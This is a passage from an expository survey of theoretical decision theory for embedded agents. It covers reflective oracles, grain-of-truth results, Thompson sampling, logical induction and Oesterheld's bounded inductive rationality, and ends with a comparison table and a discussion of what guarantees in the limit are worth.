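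The proof doesn't show how to find the oracle's answers, but a computer can find them for a small, closed group of programs. For a finite list of n questions whose programs ask the oracle only questions on the list, at most B times per run, Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game with n·(2B + 1) players whose equilibria give the answers. A computer can't do this for all programs, because a program could then calculate the oracle's answer about itself and do the opposite.

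### Learning to predict other learners

The players of Matching Pennies knew each other's programs, but players may instead have to learn about each other over many rounds. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that play in a repeated game approaches a Nash equilibrium if the players maximise expected utility and each starts by assigning positive probability to what the others actually do. This positive probability is called a *grain of truth*.

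It is hard to find a set of strategies that gives every player a grain of truth, because the set must also contain the players' best replies to their beliefs about the set. One small set that works, for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, contains the strategies that cooperate until a certain round or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. Whatever probabilities a player assigns to these strategies, one of them is a best reply. But if we add the strategy that copies the opponent's last move, the best reply may fall outside the set. AIXI has the same problem because it considers only computable worlds, and it isn't computable itself, so none of those worlds contains it.

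*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) solves this problem by letting all agents and environments use the same reflective oracle. Its set contains everything that programs with this oracle can compute, including all ordinary programs. The set also contains the agents that maximise expected utility over it, because such an agent can find its best action by asking the oracle to compare values. Ties between actions make AIXI harder to compute, but they don't matter here because the oracle may answer a tie either way and both actions are equally good.

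Leike and colleagues also prove that some reflective oracle is limit computable. Their algorithm numbers all the questions and builds up a table of answers.

1. At stage k, the table covers the first k questions and gives each a probability that is a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ.
2. The algorithm runs the programs in these questions for k steps, using the table in place of the oracle. It rejects the table if the results already break the oracle's rules.
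3. If the table passes, the algorithm adds the next question and makes the probabilities finer. If no extension passes, it goes back and tries a different table.

Each table has finitely many extensions, and an oracle exists for the tables to approximate. The algorithm therefore returns to any given stage only finitely often, and the answers settle. The algorithm would be far too slow to use in practice, since there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible tables for the first ten questions. No algorithm can calculate how long to wait for a given accuracy, because the oracle would then be computable.

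Agents that don't know which game they are playing can play badly even if their beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give the truth a positive probability. In an example by Leike and colleagues, one player of Matching Pennies repeats "heads, heads, tails" and the other always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds, but would win all of them by always playing heads. The second would win all of them by repeating "tails, tails, heads". Each keeps to its routine because it starts out almost certain that any departure would lead to a reward of 0 forever, so it never tries anything that would reveal the truth.

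*Thompson sampling* explores more. The agent draws a possible environment at random, weighted by its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that if all agents do this, then for every margin epsilon, the probability that each agent's policy is within epsilon of a best reply approaches 1. This holds in any computable game, even if the agents don't know at first that other agents exist. The agents needn't learn good replies to situations that never arise.

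### How much depends on the shared oracle

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives a full proof for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, a repeated game that the players know. The 2016 paper had claimed this result without a detailed proof, and had said that every player must know that the others maximise expected utility, which turns out to be unnecessary. Wyeth and colleagues also construct a set of policies for Self-AIXI, the agent that predicts its own behaviour instead of planning. Self-AIXI belongs to this set, so it can hold consistent beliefs about itself.

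They also explain how their result fits with a 2001 impossibility result by Dean Foster and Peyton Young. If small random amounts are added to the payoffs in Matching Pennies, the two actions almost never have exactly equal values, so rational players don't randomise. But a player who doesn't randomise is either unpredictable to the other player or open to exploitation, so rational players can't learn to predict each other.

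Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set of games is countable, so it can't include payoffs changed by arbitrary real numbers. They add that the oracle can create exact ties. Some programs in the set never halt, and the oracle can set probabilities for them freely. These probabilities affect the players' beliefs and therefore how they value their actions.

The oracle therefore both informs the players and coordinates them. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the crucial assumption that everyone uses the same oracle, but suggest it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

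Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, change what the agent makes predictions about. Their agent assigns probabilities to whole universes, which are programs that produce both its own actions and its observations. What it does is then evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose that it plays the Prisoner's Dilemma and thinks the other player will make the same move as it does with probability s, whichever move that is. Cooperating is worth 2s, and defecting is worth

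1·s + 3·(1 − s) = 3 − 2s.

The agent cooperates if s is above 3/4. Against an exact copy, s is 1, so both cooperate, unlike the agents in *Reflective Oracles*.

These agents need a grain of truth too. Meulemans and colleagues provide one with a new oracle, the *Reflective Universal Inductor*, which they prove exists. It answers questions about the predictions of a weighted mixture of programs, and those programs can call the same oracle. The mixture leaves out programs that never halt, whereas a reflective oracle assigns them outputs. But agents that use the new oracle must all start with the same prior probabilities and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead, two restrictions that reflective oracles don't impose.

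Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under further technical conditions, their agents approach an equilibrium in which each acts almost optimally according to its own beliefs. This is weaker than acting optimally, since beliefs about untried actions may remain wrong. They also show that a condition used in an earlier convergence argument for Self-AIXI fails for the standard mixture, which gives simpler programs more weight. Their agents don't need this condition because they plan further ahead over time.

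### Prices for unproved statements

The agents above use an oracle to find out what programs do. A real agent may know a program's text without having had time to run it. *Logical Induction* (2016) presents an algorithm that, without an oracle, assigns a probability to every mathematical statement and keeps revising those probabilities. The statements can be about long computations, the agent's own program or the algorithm's own probabilities.

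*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea as a stock market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the sentence on a given day is the price at which it will buy or sell a share. A slower process gradually proves more sentences. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader who calculates in polynomial time and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits.

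For example, suppose the market prices a new sentence each day, always of the form "this digit of π is 7" for some very distant digit. As far as anyone can tell, about a tenth of these sentences are true. If the price stayed at 20 cents, a trader could sell one share a day and earn about 10 cents a share on average. The price must therefore settle near 10 cents, unless some fast trader can find a pattern in the digits. Similarly, if every program in a simple series outputs 0, the prices will come to reflect this long before anyone could finish running the programs.

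The market can also price sentences about itself. Take the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If the price were clearly lower than 50 cents, the sentence would be true and traders would buy. If it were clearly higher, the sentence would be false and they would sell. So the price settles very close to 50 cents. The sentence is still either true or false, depending on the exact price, but traders can't exploit this because in this model their trades must change gradually as the price changes. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that logical inductors come to strongly trust their own reasoning. Löb's theorem prevents PA from proving the corresponding claim about itself, but it doesn't rule out this result because the inductor only assigns the claim a high probability and doesn't prove it.

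One way to find each day's prices is to combine a growing list of traders into a single trader, then search for prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing, however the open questions turn out. Such prices exist by another fixed-point theorem. The method is computable but useless in practice, because even with 20 sentences and prices in whole cents, there are about 10⁴⁰ possible price lists.

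No algorithm can calculate how long the prices take to converge. If a program M halts, the sentence "M halts" is provable and its price approaches $1. If M never halts, the price approaches something lower. If it approached $1 too, the price of "M never halts" would approach zero, and a trader could buy one share of that sentence at 50 cents, another at 25, another at 12.5 and so on, spending at most $1 on an unlimited number of shares that nobody could ever prove worthless. So if we could calculate when each price was within a given distance of its limit, we could solve the halting problem. We would run M and estimate the limit of the price of "M halts" more and more accurately until either M halted or the limit turned out to be below $1.

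A logical inductor also provides only expectations, so an agent still needs a rule for choosing. It might choose the action with the highest expected utility, conditional on taking that action. Suppose that, in the problem with the two notes, the agent never takes the $10. Bets on what would happen if it did are then always called off, so nobody profits by correcting a wrong price. The agent can go on believing that the $10 is worthless, much as it would with a spurious proof. It has to take the $10 occasionally so that the bets are settled.

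### Testing promises

The central idea of *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, 2023) is to require such trials. The agent faces a long series of decision problems, which may include bets on digits of π and games against other agents. Competing *hypotheses* each supply recommended actions and promised rewards. Roughly, the agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose recommendations yield the high rewards promised.

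These tests prevent the mistake with the two notes. Some simple hypothesis recommends the $10 note and predicts a reward of $10, so the agent tries it and gets $10. In a repeated Newcomb's problem with an accurate predictor, a hypothesis might recommend taking both boxes and predict $1,001,000, but the agent gets only $1,000 by following it. A hypothesis that recommends taking a single box and predicts $1,000,000 is correct. The agent judges each hypothesis by the results of following it, so it doesn't need a theory of what would have happened otherwise.

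The tests can take the form of an auction. Each hypothesis has a budget and bids the reward it promises. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the action and receives the reward. Suppose a lottery pays 0.5 on average. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 loses 0.4 each time it wins the auction, so a budget of 10 lasts about 25 wins. A hypothesis that promises 0.5 breaks even and can keep bidding. Oesterheld proves that agents of this kind learn to value lotteries at their expected reward, even if the lottery is a computation that only looks random to them.

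The auction could keep testing old hypotheses by giving each one a small allowance, such as 1/t in round t. The total grows without limit, reaching about 14 after a million rounds, but the average per round approaches zero, so the cost of testing becomes negligible in the long run.

A computer can run such an auction by starting with a short list of hypotheses and adding new ones slowly. If each hypothesis takes a second to evaluate, a list of 1,000 adds about 17 minutes to every decision. The computer may take a very long time to reach a good hypothesis near the end of a very long list, much as Levin's search does with a good program far down its list.

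How well a player does against other agents depends on what those agents learn. Oesterheld proves a folk theorem about the strategies that such agents can converge to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee a payoff of at least 1 by defecting. The theorem therefore allows mutual cooperation, but also outcomes that are worse for one or both players.

### What a guarantee in the limit is worth

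The methods differ in whether anyone can use them and in what they promise.

| Method | Can a computer run it? | How fast does it converge? | What does it achieve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective oracle, known programs | Only for small closed groups; otherwise only in the limit | No computable bound | Best replies to the other players |
| Reflective oracle, Thompson sampling | Only in the limit | No bound proved | Nearly best replies, eventually |
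| Reflective Universal Inductor | No, it needs an uncomputable oracle | Total prediction error is bounded; computing time is not | Nearly optimal choices by the agent's own beliefs |
| Logical induction | In principle, but far too slowly | No computable bound | Consistent expectations, without a rule for choosing |
| Bounded inductive rationality | Yes, with few hypotheses | Depends on when the good hypotheses get tested | Rewards that match the best promises that hold up |

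One objection is that a guarantee in the limit implies little about any particular decision. Such a guarantee would still hold if we replaced an agent's first billion choices with coin tosses. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) criticizes the theory of logical induction for giving no effective estimate of how much computation a task will need.

The objection is even stronger if some mistakes are permanent. Suppose that pressing a button ends all rewards forever. An agent that uses Thompson sampling may press it while exploring. Every policy then earns 0, so the agent still succeeds by the theorem's standard, which compares it only with the best that is still possible. An agent that has to test every hypothesis faces the same danger if one of them predicts a large reward for pressing the button.

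One reply is that a guarantee about the limit still rules out serious failures, such as taking the $5 note forever. A stronger reply is that some guarantees also limit the mistakes made along the way. Meulemans and colleagues cite a result that the total prediction error of a Bayesian mixture is at most proportional to log(1/w), where w is the weight the mixture gives to the true environment. If w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and we measure error as the expected number of extra bits needed to record the observations, the total over all rounds is at most 100 bits. The expected error can therefore exceed a tenth of a bit in at most 1,000 rounds.

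This bound is useful for an agent that makes millions of similar choices with small stakes. It helps much less with a one-time decision, because it doesn't identify which rounds will be bad. It also measures prediction errors rather than the rewards lost through them, and it ignores the computing time the predictions take. For logical induction, no computable bound on convergence exists in general, so a guarantee about a particular deadline requires limiting the statements or programs involved.
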